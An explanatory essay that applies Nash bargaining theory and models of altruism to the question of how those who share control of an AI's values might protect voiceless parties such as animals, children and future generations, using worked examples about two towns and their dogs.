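# Can bargainers' care for others protect those with no say over an AI's values?

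## Who bargains over an AI's values and who is left outside

When several people, companies or states share control of one powerful AI system, they have to agree on what it should aim at. The bargainers are those whose agreement is needed. Many others, including young children, animals and people not yet born, will live with the result but have no part in the decision. Economists have a fairly exact theory of what bargainers would agree on, and AI researchers have begun to borrow it. But the theory starts from a list of bargainers and has no rule for deciding who belongs on it.

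Suppose two towns, Hill and Shore, must agree on the aims of one AI that will manage land and money for both. The people of Hill love their dogs and their grandchildren, while the people of Shore have nothing against either but give them little thought. A dog or a two-year-old is a voiceless party, meaning a being that the outcome affects but that can neither bargain nor withhold agreement. The dogs' welfare still affects the talks, because Hill's negotiators want the dogs to do well and will give something up for that. Care here means the part of a bargainer's preferences that concerns how another being fares.

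People can care a great deal about others in total but only a little about each person. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, the economist Bergstrom (2004) cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina. Respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. When the benefit extended to the whole United States, they would pay only about six times as much as for themselves. Bergstrom acknowledges that such hypothetical answers may overstate people's altruism.

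### Why anyone would bargain over an AI

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagined two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together, and a couple whose shared household robot receives conflicting orders. Critch thought disagreement would always remain, despite any hope for an ethical principle that everybody accepts at once. If the parties cannot agree on what the machine should do, each may prefer a machine of its own. The couple would then have two robots working against each other, and the nations could enter an arms race that leaves each less time to check that its system is safe. The argument for bargaining is therefore practical before it is moral, because a shared system will exist only if the owners benefit from sharing it. Owners have leverage because they can walk away, which a dog, for example, cannot do.

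In the simplest version of Critch's model, the players share the same beliefs about the world and bargain over the weights in a sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, which an efficient machine then maximizes. (A utility is a number that expresses how much someone prefers an outcome.) When their beliefs differ, the machine must shift priority over time toward the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes, instead of keeping the weights fixed. In both versions only players get weights, so the dogs count only if Hill's utility includes them.

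A more recent proposal includes more parties in the bargain. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from an ideal in which everyone a decision might affect negotiates together. That is rarely feasible, so they want AI systems to approximate the result. A system might apply a rule people have already settled on, or run a "virtual bargain", modelling what each affected party wants and working out what they would accept. It should use the less demanding method when the stakes are low and the case is familiar.

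They tried this by prompting language models on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open the protected file of a research collaborator who can't be reached. A common rule gave the right answer in half the cases, and everyone would gain from breaking it in the other half. Models told to follow rules did poorly on the second half. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both halves but used the most computation. But the team wrote the cases itself and set the correct answers by the same standard of mutual benefit that the bargaining prompt asks for. The result is therefore decent evidence that models can carry out the procedure, but much weaker evidence that the procedure is the right one.

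A simulated bargain can in principle include anyone the AI can model, because nobody has to be present. Yet Levine and colleagues also describe a contract as something self-interested agents freely join because it beats their best outside option, and it is hard to say what a newborn's outside option is. The people who can make or break the deal are a different group here from the beings it affects, and Hill's dogs belong only to the second group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) calls the first group "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from an AI system, and the second "stakeholders", whom the system affects directly or indirectly.

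### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose the list is fixed. What would the parties agree on? The standard answer comes from the mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Start from the disagreement point, which is what each bargainer would get if no agreement were reached. A bargainer's gain is the difference between its utility under a deal and its utility at that point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible deal with the largest product of gains:

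(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Suppose two towns, Hill and Shore, are dividing 1 unit of land. Each values land in proportion to the amount it gets, and both get nothing if the talks fail. If Hill takes x, the product of their gains is x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2. If Hill already holds 0.2 and would keep it without a deal, while Shore would still have nothing, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.6. Each town gains 0.4 from the deal, but Hill ends up with more land because it would have more than Shore if the talks failed.

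Nash did not simply pick the product because it looked fair. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only this rule meets them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives the modern list of four:

- Pareto optimality: no other available deal would make one bargainer better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same.
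- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.
- Invariance to affine transformations: measuring one bargainer's utility from a different zero or in different units changes nothing about the deal.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and Nash counts lotteries as available deals. So all the available deals fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two bargainers and has (1, 1) on its outer edge. For the whole square, (1, 1) is the only solution that satisfies symmetry and efficiency. Restricting the square to the available deals removes only irrelevant alternatives,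 so (1, 1) remains the answer.

Other rules can divide the land differently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 paper on game theory and machine learning, gives an example in which one party's utility equals its share and the other, more risk-averse party's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first party two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, gives the first party about 0.62.

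Some evidence suggests that the product also matches what people regard as a good compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, showed participants proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by 101 dollars for two groups and by 1 dollar for the third, while another cut it by 51 dollars for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Across the cases where the sum and the product favoured different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

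This protection for whoever would get least is an attraction of the Nash product, but it extends only to those whose gains are in the product. A deal scores close to zero if it leaves Shore with almost nothing, but it can score very well even if the dogs get almost nothing. The difficulty is hard to see in Nash's paper because he considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He also assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and dogs and infants meet none of these conditions.

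### Starting from every living human

Another proposal starts with far more people than a machine's owners. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that an AI should do what living humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains "extrapolated" with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. Because the diamond is actually in box B, Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B, even though he decided on A. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style account, recommends CEV only to builders who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and not for anyone's first attempt.

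CEV differs from a Nash bargain in that the AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60 percent. But bargaining returns where wishes conflict. Arbital suggests something like a parliament, in which each person has a limited share of influence and can use more of it on the questions that matter most to them.

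CEV starts from the wishes of a set of beings called its extrapolation base, which plays much the same role as the list of bargainers. The base is everyone now alive, including very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. Arbital's reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that the children will live in the future in question, that their relatives might otherwise take offence, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on. The base excludes the dead. It also excludes animals, partly for fear of building in a mistake, and Yudkowsky would leave any citizenship for chimpanzees to a later decision by humanity's extrapolated majority. Of Hill's voiceless parties, the base therefore includes the grandchildren already born but not the dogs or the great-grandchildren.

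Being included in the base may not by itself help an infant much. Yudkowsky worried that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind with no outside influence might produce a sort of super-infant instead of an adult, because the expectation that babies grow into people is found in their parents and their genes, not in their own psychology. Someone else's wishes would have to guide the process. A reader's comment on the Arbital page questions the boundary for a different reason. According to the comment, one could as easily give equal weight to every creature with wishes to extrapolate, to every human who has ever lived, or to the people who would have existed in later generations, and none of these is a natural enough stopping point to rule out the others.

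### Three ways to count

A being's welfare can affect the final outcome in three ways. The adults of Hill are bargainers, so their gain is a factor in the product and they can refuse a bad deal. The dogs could have a trustee, who would take part in the bargain and represent only them. If Hill, Shore and the trustee were dividing 1 unit, none of them cared about the others, and all would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution would give each a third. Or the dogs could depend entirely on others' care, with no seat and no factor of their own. Their effective weight, meaning how much the final outcome responds to their welfare, would then depend on how much Hill cares about them and how much Hill gains from the deal. If Hill stopped caring and Shore still didn't care, the dogs' effective weight would be zero.

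If a being has its own seat in the bargain and other bargainers also care about it, its welfare may be counted twice. Bergstrom gives an example of how this can go wrong. Alice and Bob, who are fond of each other, can rent a larger apartment for an extra 250 dollars a month. It has a study that Alice values at 100 dollars and a lounge that Bob values at 100, and each would pay another 50 for the other to have their room. The benefits total 300 dollars, so it seems they should take it. But if they split the extra rent, each pays 125 dollars for a room worth 100 to them and dislikes seeing the other overpay, so both end up worse off. The 300 dollars includes each one's pleasure in the other's room but omits their concern about the other's rent.

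The kind of care a bargainer has also matters. A pure altruist wants for others what they want for themselves; Bergstrom defines pure altruism as sympathy that agrees with the other's own view of their well-being. A paternalistic altruist wants some particular thing for another, whether or not the other wants it. In Hill's example, one dog owner wants her dog to be happy, and another wants his dog at home. If the AI finds a farm where both dogs would be happier, the first owner, a pure altruist, lets her dog go, while the second, a paternalistic altruist, refuses.

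*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) draws a similar contrast formally. It describes a parent by a rule that turns a child's preferences into the aims the parent adopts. A paternalist's rule gives the same aims whatever the child prefers. An altruist, on the paper's definition, may still overrule the child, but only where the parent's own underlying preferences and the child's really conflict. This difference can matter a great deal in a bargain over an AI. A paternalistic dog owner may bargain as hard as an altruistic one and use as much of Hill's bargaining strength, but he uses it to keep the dog at home. If the dog would do better elsewhere, his care works against its welfare. Pure altruism is also hard to apply to a dog, because somebody has to judge what the dog wants.

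Views differ on how much bargainers' care protects those who have no say, and on whose influence should go toward protecting them. One view is that care is enough, because people who care about animals or descendants can use some of their own influence to protect them. Another is that protection should not depend on charity, because a child is still entitled to decent treatment when no bargainer loves her. A third is that each being should count exactly once, so that it is neither ignored for having no friends nor given extra weight for having many.

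## How a bargainer's care becomes weight in the outcome

How well care protects the dogs depends first on how far it can move the deal, and for a Nash bargain a few lines of algebra settle that. Suppose the utility of bargainer i has two parts:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + aᵢ v(z)

Bargainer i's share is xᵢ. The voiceless party's share is z, which gives it welfare v(z). The number aᵢ is how strongly i cares about that welfare. If aᵢ is 0.5, one more unit of welfare for the voiceless party pleases i as much as half a unit more for i. If aᵢ is 0, i is indifferent to the voiceless party's welfare.

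This is pure altruism, because i responds to v, the dogs' own welfare. Modeling a paternalistic owner would require a different function in place of v.

### From care to weight

Nash bargainers choose the deal with the largest product of gains. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and both peak at the same deal, so one can maximize the sum instead. Economists often add a number pᵢ for each bargainer's power, which gives the "asymmetric" Nash solution. The bargainers then maximize

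p₁ log(U₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(U₂ − d₂)

where dᵢ is what bargainer i would get without an agreement. Theories differ on where the power comes from. *Bargaining via Weber’s law* (2024), for example, derives it from psychology, using the constant in Weber's law, which concerns the smallest change a person can notice.

Now let the voiceless party's welfare rise by a tiny amount while everyone's own share stays the same. Bargainer i's utility rises by aᵢ times that amount. The logarithm of a gain rises by the increase divided by the gain itself, so i's term in the sum grows at the rate pᵢaᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ). Adding this up over all the bargainers gives the voiceless party's effective weight:

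W = sum of pᵢ aᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ)

The top of each fraction is power times care, so someone who adores dogs but has no power adds nothing, and neither does a powerful person who is indifferent to them. If every aᵢ is zero, so is the weight. The bottom is i's gain from the deal, so care counts for more when the person who cares has gained little. The disagreement payoff dᵢ also matters, and because it includes i's feelings about what would happen to the dogs if the talks failed, a threat against the dogs can lower it.

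A bargainer who is about to get almost nothing has a tiny denominator and therefore a huge weight, which is how the Nash product protects whoever would get least. The dogs have no denominator of their own, though a trustee would give them one. Without one, being badly off helps them in the bargain only because a little land then does them a lot of good, and only to the extent that some bargainer cares about that good.

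The same reasoning gives each bargainer's own share a weight of pᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ). If both bargainers keep something for themselves, these two weights must be equal, because otherwise moving a little land from one to the other would raise the sum. Land for the voiceless party must also be worth as much at the margin as land for a bargainer. Putting the two conditions together gives

(a₁ + a₂) × v′(z) = 1

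where v′(z) is the extra welfare from a little more land. Power and disagreement payoffs have dropped out. They still decide how the bargainers divide the rest, but the voiceless party's share depends only on the total strength of care. This neat result needs both bargainers to keep something, and it needs each of them to value every unit of their own land equally, however much they have.

### The two towns and the dogs

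Suppose Hill and Shore are dividing 1 unit of land and have equal power, so each pᵢ is 1/2. Hill gives its dogs' welfare a weight of 0.5, and Shore gives it none. With z units of land, the dogs' welfare is v = 2√z, so each additional bit of land does them less good than the last. Without an agreement, everyone gets 0, including the dogs. Hill's utility is its own land, x, plus 0.5 × 2√z, which comes to x + √z. Shore's utility is just its own land.

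Extra land for the dogs raises Hill's utility at the rate 1/(2√z), and extra land for Hill itself raises it at the rate 1. These rates are equal when z = 0.25, so the dogs get 0.25 and the towns divide the remaining 0.75. The dogs' share gives Hill a utility of 0.5, so the towns' gains are equal when Hill's land plus 0.5 equals Shore's land. Hill therefore gets 0.125 and Shore 0.625, and each town ends with a utility of 0.625.

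The dogs' effective weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.4. The weight on either town's own land is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. At z = 0.25, extra land raises the dogs' welfare at the rate 2, and 2 × 0.4 is also 0.8, so moving land around would gain nothing.

The economist Gary Becker's model of altruism contains no bargaining. As Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism*, the altruist keeps transferring dollars as long as another dollar is worth more to him spent on the beneficiary than on himself. If each town simply received half the land instead of bargaining over it, Hill would follow the same rule, giving the dogs 0.25 and keeping 0.25. Shore would have 0.5.

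The dogs get 0.25 in both cases, but Hill keeps only half as much for itself in the bargain. Hill gives up 0.375 compared with the even split that two indifferent towns would have reached. Of this, 0.25 goes to the dogs and 0.125 goes to Shore, where it doesn't help the dogs.

### Why Shore gains from Hill's care

Under free giving, Hill's utility is 0.75, with 0.25 from land and 0.5 from pleasure in its dogs. Shore's utility is 0.5, so the product is 0.375. The Nash solution counts Hill's pleasure as a gain from the agreement like any other, so Hill appears to have gained too much relative to Shore. Moving 0.125 of land to Shore makes the two utilities equal and raises the product to about 0.391.

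If the talks fail, Shore loses its land, while Hill loses its land and its dogs' welfare. Because Hill has more to lose, Shore can hold out for more. Hill would do better to hide its affection for the dogs, take half and give to them afterwards, provided the agreement leaves it free to do so.

Whether Hill gives up too much depends on what the towns should share equally. If it is satisfaction, Hill has no complaint, because the towns are equally satisfied. But if it is land, Hill is giving its neighbour extra land for being kind to a third party.

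The dogs also lose when care is stronger. Once Hill's care exceeds about 0.58, Hill keeps no land for itself in the bargain. The dogs get one third and Shore two thirds, whether Hill's care is 0.6 or 6. More care makes no difference because Hill's utility is now just a multiple of √z, and the Nash solution does not depend on the units in which a bargainer measures utility. If Hill had instead received half the land and given freely with a care of 1, it would have given the dogs the whole half, a sixth of a unit more than they get through bargaining.

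### When there is more to divide

If the total rises from 1 unit to 10, the dogs still get 0.25, because the condition for their share has not changed. Hill gets 4.625 and Shore gets 5.125. The dogs' share of the total falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. Hill still gives up 0.125 more than it would by giving to the dogs freely, and that extra amount goes to Shore.

Economists know this pattern from families. In *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, Bergstrom (1995) describes a household with 10 dollars to divide between its two members' private spending and something they share, such as heating. If Y is the amount spent on the shared good, one member's utility is private spending plus √Y and the other's is private spending plus 3√Y. As long as both have some private spending, every efficient arrangement puts exactly 4 dollars into the shared good, however they split the rest. If one member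 has no private spending left, the amount falls below 4, just as the dogs' share falls when Hill has little power. Bergstrom also warns that this kind of utility function is unsatisfactory for many purposes, because extra income never changes demand for the shared good.

The dogs get a fixed amount of land because we assumed that a town's thousandth acre is worth as much to it as its first. Suppose instead that each extra acre is worth less to a town, as it is to the dogs, so that x units are worth 2√x. Hill's care for the dogs is still 0.5. The dogs now get 0.1 units out of 1 and 1 unit out of 10, which is less than before when land is scarce and four times as much when it is plentiful. This agrees with Friedman's account, in which an altruist gives more as he grows richer because each extra dollar is worth less to him.

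| Case | Hill keeps | Shore keeps | Dogs get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, each town takes half and Hill gives freely | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 unit, Nash bargain | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 10 units, Nash bargain | 4.625 | 5.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 unit, Nash bargain, towns' own benefits flatten | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 units, Nash bargain, towns' own benefits flatten | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Hill also no longer gives up extra land to Shore in the last two rows. Shore gets exactly half, and Hill divides its own half with the dogs as it would have by giving freely. In the earlier version, Hill's care worked like a fixed bonus that the bargain split with Shore. Here it multiplies Hill's utility by about 1.12, however much land Hill and its dogs have between them. Multiplying utility by a constant only changes its units, so it doesn't affect the deal.

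The extra land for the dogs can even come from Shore's share instead of Hill's. Suppose each town benefits less and less from additional land for itself, but each additional unit for the dogs does as much good as the last, perhaps because there are always more strays to rescue. Let v = z, with 10 units to divide and Hill's care again at 0.5. If Hill had half the land and gave from it freely, it would keep 4 units and the dogs would get 1. In the bargain Hill still keeps 4, but the dogs get 1.33 and Shore gets only 4.67. Shore concedes the difference because Hill always has a good use for more land and is therefore harder to satisfy.

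Altruists give up too much in a Nash bargain if their care is easier to satisfy than the other side's wants, but they come out ahead if it is harder to satisfy. In a bargain over resources far beyond what anybody needs, people seem unlikely to value their own last unit as much as their first. The version with a fixed 0.25 therefore illustrates the mechanism but probably understates what voiceless parties would get from a very rich future.

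### Whose care counts, and how many beings it covers

A town's bargaining power affects the dogs differently in the two versions. When a town's own benefits do not flatten, the dogs get 0.25 out of 1 unit as long as Hill has at least 40 percent of the power. Below 40 percent, Hill has no land of its own left and the dogs' share shrinks, to 0.11 when Hill has 20 percent. When a town's own benefits flatten, the dogs' share is always proportional to Hill's power, so they get 0.16 when Hill has 80 percent and 0.04 when it has 20 percent. People who love the dogs but whose agreement nobody needs add nothing to the dogs' share in either version.

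The formula does not include the number of beings affected. Suppose Hill has 100 dogs and shares a river with a million fish. It cares about the dogs as a group at 0.5 and about the fish as a group at 0.05, and both groups get welfare from land at the same diminishing rate. In the original version, with 1 unit of land to divide, the dogs get 0.25 and the fish get 0.0025. The fish receive a tenth as much care as the dogs but a hundredth as much land, and each dog ends up with a million times as much land as each fish.

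The number of those with no say can still matter through the bargainers' own feelings. If Hill cared separately and equally about every fish, a thousand fish would get a thousand times as much as one, at least until Hill ran short of land. People's care for others seems to grow much more slowly than their number, as the Greensboro survey suggests.

Care does add up across bargainers, and a bargain can do much more for those they care about than separate gifts can. Suppose Hill and Shore both care about the dogs at 0.3, there is again 1 unit of land, and each town's benefit from its own land does not flatten. If each town takes half and gives separately, the dogs get 0.09 in total. Each town stops there because it values a further bit of land more if it keeps it than if the dogs get it. Neither counts the pleasure that its gift brings to the other town. When they bargain, they count both towns'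 pleasure, so the dogs get 0.36 and each town's utility rises from 0.635 to 0.68. As Bergstrom puts it, the well-being of someone whom several people love becomes a "public good", and separate gifts will not produce enough of it. Those who care have to coordinate, and negotiating over a shared AI would give them a chance to do so.

### Bargainers who care about each other

Most published models of altruism in bargaining concern husbands and wives, who care about each other and both have a say. In *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, Pollak (2022) complains that bargaining theory has mostly ignored altruism even in the family, where everyone agrees it matters. Pollak shows that altruism rules out some possible agreements and adds no new ones.

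If a husband and wife are dividing 1 unit and both are egoists, any split could be the outcome, depending on what each would get if the talks failed. But if the wife, deciding alone, would give her husband 0.3, and he, deciding alone, would give her 0.2, then his share must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. They would not leave him with 0.1, for example, because both would prefer that he get 0.3. Pollak's proof relies only on the fact that bargainers do not settle on a deal when another would suit both of them better, so it covers the Nash solution and every other efficient rule.

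Similarly, once Hill cares about the dogs, a deal in which Hill keeps some land and they get none is inefficient, because the first scrap of land for them is worth more to Hill than what it gives up. Hill's care therefore guarantees the dogs some land, however hard Shore bargains, as long as Hill still has land to give. Pollak gives the historical example of married women in nineteenth-century England and America, who had few legal rights and for a long time could not own property, yet often did better than a model of bargaining between egoists would predict. Pollak thinks altruism explains this best. The example motivates the model but does not test it, since custom or other effects of affection could explain some of the same facts.

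Pollak also discusses the economist Pierre-André Chiappori's "collective" model of the household, which assumes that couples reach an efficient agreement. In the early version, they reach it within the marriage, and the model specifies no bargaining rule. In the current version, they reach it beforehand, in a competitive marriage market that leaves no room for bargaining. Like the Nash solution, the model assumes efficiency, but without a bargaining rule we can't use it to work out whether Hill or Shore pays for the dogs.

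Caring about another bargainer also weakens a bargainer's own position. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, a paper on two-person bargaining, compares its results with the asymmetric Nash solution and finds that a player's bargaining power falls as the player becomes more altruistic and rises as the opponent does. The same happens with the two towns in the original example. If Shore still has no interest in dogs but cares about Hill's overall satisfaction at a strength of 0.2, Shore's land drops from 0.625 to about 0.47, and Hill's rises from 0.125 to about 0.28.

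The dogs still get 0.25. Shore now has an indirect reason to want the dogs to do well, because that pleases Hill, but it has an equally good reason to give Hill land. Hill already has the balance it wants between its dogs and itself. So a voiceless party gains less than one might expect when other bargainers care about the one who cares for it.

When two people care about each other, each one's happiness adds to the other's. Bergstrom describes how to account for this feedback when each person's happiness is their own enjoyment plus some fraction of the other's happiness. Solving the two equations together gives how much each person values every outcome, with the feedback included. This works if the two fractions multiply to less than 1. If the product is 1 or more, the feedback doesn't converge, and the remaining disagreements are ones in which each wants the other to have the better part.

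### What bargainers did for a powerless third person

The experiment in *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) comes closest to the case of Hill and Shore. Schwaninger recruited 144 university students in Vienna and had pairs of them divide 72 points, worth about 10 euros, between themselves and a third student who had no say. Each pair exchanged numerical offers on a screen for up to two minutes and could not talk. If the pair failed to agree, all three students got nothing. The students played 20 rounds with changing partners, and the main analysis covers the last 15.

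If both bargainers cared only about their own money, the Nash solution would give the third student nothing. The third student got something in 64.9 percent of the 703 agreements. But the bargainers almost always split the cost equally, keeping the same amount as each other in 94.1 percent of the agreements that gave the third student anything. None of the 720 first offers had the proposer paying more than the partner for the third student's share. Bargainers later made 890 counteroffers that raised this share, and they offered to give up more than their partner in only 31 of them.

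So Hill's extra payment did not appear. This did not always help the third student, because bargainers who could not get their partner to contribute equally usually gave nothing. Many participants gave the third student nothing when paired with one partner and a third of the points when paired with another. On average, participants were also less generous when bargaining than when dividing the points alone.

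Schwaninger explains this without giving up the Nash solution. In the best-fitting model, bargainers still maximize the product of their gains, but those gains also depend on how their own payoff compares with each other person's separately. People dislike being ahead, and they dislike being behind at least as much. A bargainer who gives up points alone moves closer to the third student but falls behind the partner, and the dislike of falling behind outweighs the benefit of moving closer. This model accounted for 79 percent of the variation in what third students received.

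In this model, the outcome can change abruptly as a bargainer's care increases. A number from 0 to 1 measures how much a bargainer dislikes being ahead. A bargainer above two thirds, choosing alone, would split the points equally among all three students. But when a bargainer at 0.7 negotiates with one at 0.45, the third student gets nothing. If the first bargainer is at 0.9 instead, the third student gets a full third. Shares in between require two bargainers whose preferences are about equally strong, so most agreements in the model give the third student either nothing or a full third. In the towns' original example, by contrast, Hill's care secures the dogs a quarter of the land however little Shore cares about them.

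The disagreement is over whether Hill minds ending up with less than Shore. The students were strangers in identical positions, the sums were small, and everyone could see who was paying. Those conditions favour insisting on equal sacrifice, and none of the students was representing their own child or pet. Parents routinely pay for their children without checking that the neighbours are doing the same. For beings that bargainers love personally, the towns' example may be the better guide. For strangers, distant descendants or wild animals, the Vienna result is more worrying, since there the least generous partner often decided the outcome.

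Care can also prevent a deal. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, added people's views about fair division to the Nash solution and found that two bargainers with strong but different views may fail to agree. This can't happen in the towns' example, because Hill and Shore have no opinion about fairness and any division that gives both something is better for them than no deal. If Hill thought justice required half the land for the dogs and Shore thought it required none, each might prefer no deal. The dogs would then get what they receive at the disagreement point, which in the example is nothing.

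Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, challenge the more basic assumption that altruism makes groups work better. They argue that altruism can change the set of achievable outcomes for the worse, and that it often invites exploitation, which family members respond to in ways that leave everyone worse off. Altruists also find it hard to enforce agreements, because they may be very reluctant to punish someone who breaks one. The Nash solution assumes that the parties will carry out whatever they agree to, so it leaves this problem out. If Shore could quietly take back the dogs' quarter-unit after the deal, and Hill was too fond of Shore to retaliate, the effective weight of 0.4 would describe the agreement but not the actual outcome.

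## The view that bargainers' care is protection enough

Some people think Hill's dogs need no seat in the bargaining, because Hill has one and can use it on their behalf. Yudkowsky defends this view at length on Arbital. Readers of CEV often ask why the AI should start from the wishes of every living human but not every living mammal, and he gives three replies.

One argument against giving mammals a seat is that it would fix in place what may be a mistake. If nearly everyone, on reflection, would want mammals' own wishes to help decide Earth's future, CEV will arrange it. If they wouldn't, Yudkowsky argues, giving mammals a seat was never right. That last step depends on his theory of ethics, in which "right" means roughly what a person would want after such reflection. Somebody who thinks a pig's suffering is bad whatever people would conclude has no reason to accept that step. Leaving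 mammals out could also be a lasting mistake, since only humans would decide whether to let them in later.

Another reply is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible. Yudkowsky imagines the other animals outvoting humans and choosing a world in which they become god-emperors ruling over suffering animals. One can care how a creature fares without wanting to give its wishes power. The risk of terrible wishes is a good reason to keep animals out of the extrapolation base, but a weaker reason not to give them a trustee. A trustee for Hill's dogs would ask for food and space without having to work out what a superintelligent dog might want.

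Arbital concedes that the people who build the AI could also use these two replies to justify leaving out the rest of humanity, on the grounds that including everyone might be a mistake and that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. So the case for a base of all humans and no animals rests mostly on the remaining reply, which is about fairness.

### Who should pay for the dogs

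According to that reply, people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Yudkowsky imagines somebody objecting that it would be more just to build the protection in from the start, so that nobody has to give anything up for it. He answers that others may not think that just, and that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to the objector rather than to Alice, who disagrees. If a majority doesn't want animals protected, he thinks those who do should have to use some of their bargaining strength to get that protection. The aim is to avoid a fight over who rules the world, which is less likely if no cause is favoured from the start.

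Suppose that in the original bargain over 1 unit of land, the dogs had a trustee with as much power as each town. Their share would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, Shore's would fall from 0.625 to 0.5, and Hill would keep no land. Yet Hill's utility would rise from 0.625 to about 0.71, because Hill enjoys the dogs' welfare. Shore would object that the trustee is much like a second negotiator for Hill. Hill would have the same complaint if Shore could add a seat for something that only Shore loved.

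This complaint is reasonable if protecting dogs is just something Hill wants, like a park or a better road. It is much less reasonable if the dogs are entitled to protection, because then Shore has the same duty to protect them as Hill does, and the fairness rule puts the burden only on people who already accept that duty.

### When a small minority can decide the matter

Yudkowsky also thinks that protecting others would often require people to give up little. He argues that a vegan should not need to seize control of CEV for it to protect animals, because few people would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence could satisfy their wants in other ways. Even a small group that strongly objected should therefore prevail.

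The effective-weight formula bears this out under a condition. Suppose all bargainers have equal power and a fraction m of them want to end some harmful practice. Ending it is worth s to each of them, which is the strength of their care times the improvement in the animals' welfare. It costs each of the others c. If both amounts are small compared with what people gain from the whole deal, ending the practice raises the Nash product when

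m × s / G > (1 − m) × c / H

where G is the gain of each person who objects to the practice and H is the gain of each of the others. If these gains are equal, the objectors win when s/c is greater than (1 − m)/m. A tenth of the population must care more than 9 times as much as each of the others stands to lose. For a twentieth the figure is 19 times, and for a hundredth it is 99.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, five want to end animal farming and the other 95 would slightly miss real meat. If ending farming is worth 30 to each of the five and real meat is worth 1 to each of the others, the totals are 150 against 95, and farming ends. If real meat is worth 2 to each of the others, their total rises to 190, and farming continues. The argument therefore depends heavily on good substitutes for meat. It doesn't require the minority to add up welfare animal by animal. A comment in the *AGI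 & Animals Symposium*, an online discussion of how advanced AI might affect animals, suggests that people could want to end animal exploitation without being utilitarians who count every animal.

The minority may have to give up a lot of land to get its way. Suppose the 100 people can compensate one another in land, each has plenty of it, and every unit is worth the same to them. The bargain then gives everyone an equal gain. Each of the five objectors gives up 29.45 units, and each of the other 95 people receives 1.55 as compensation for a loss of 1. Each objector would have needed to give up only 19 units to make up the others' losses. The other 10.45 units are the majority's share of the objectors' satisfaction, for the same reason that Shore gained from Hill's love of dogs.

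The outcome also depends on what would happen without a deal. If farming would continue anyway, the objectors' disagreement payoff already includes their distress about it, so they can still gain from a deal that leaves farming alone. But if the deal would introduce some new cruelty, their distress about it reduces their gain. If even one objector's gain falls to zero, so does the product, and the deal fails. A minority that cares strongly is therefore much better placed to prevent new cruelty than to end existing cruelty.

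Yudkowsky acknowledges that the minority would lose if 90 percent of people enjoyed owning artificial beings as slaves so much that no strong objection could outweigh their enjoyment.

### Machines that care more than their makers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a similar position without starting from a bargain. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about these preferences and learn about them from what people do. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, the host Robert Wiblin asked whether this gives animals too little protection, since they count only through people's wishes for them.

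Russell agreed that people probably give animals too little moral weight, but thought it hard to argue for machines that care more about animals than their makers do. In Russell's view, nobody can consistently want a machine to do what they don't want done. Wiblin suggested that an AI could try to find out what is morally best and do that instead. Russell doesn't believe in an objective moral truth, and added that if there were one, it would have to be independent of which species built the machine, so human benefit might hardly figure in it.

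The point about consistency is convincing for one person whose wishes are stable, but it doesn't settle what a group should do. Some of the group may want the machine to protect animals while others don't, as Wiblin remarked, and then whatever the machine does will go against somebody's wishes. Even one person can have reason to want a machine that is kinder than they usually manage to be, just as people trying to quit smoking give their cigarettes to a friend.

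Russell allows for this by separating what people do from what they prefer. People are making much of the Earth less habitable, though they don't prefer that result. Russell regards the exploitation of animals as similarly short-sighted and hopes AI systems could help people notice the gap between their actions and their preferences. The care that counts is therefore what people would show if they acted on their real preferences, not what they show when they buy food. This makes the view more protective than it first appears, but it also makes the protection harder to predict.

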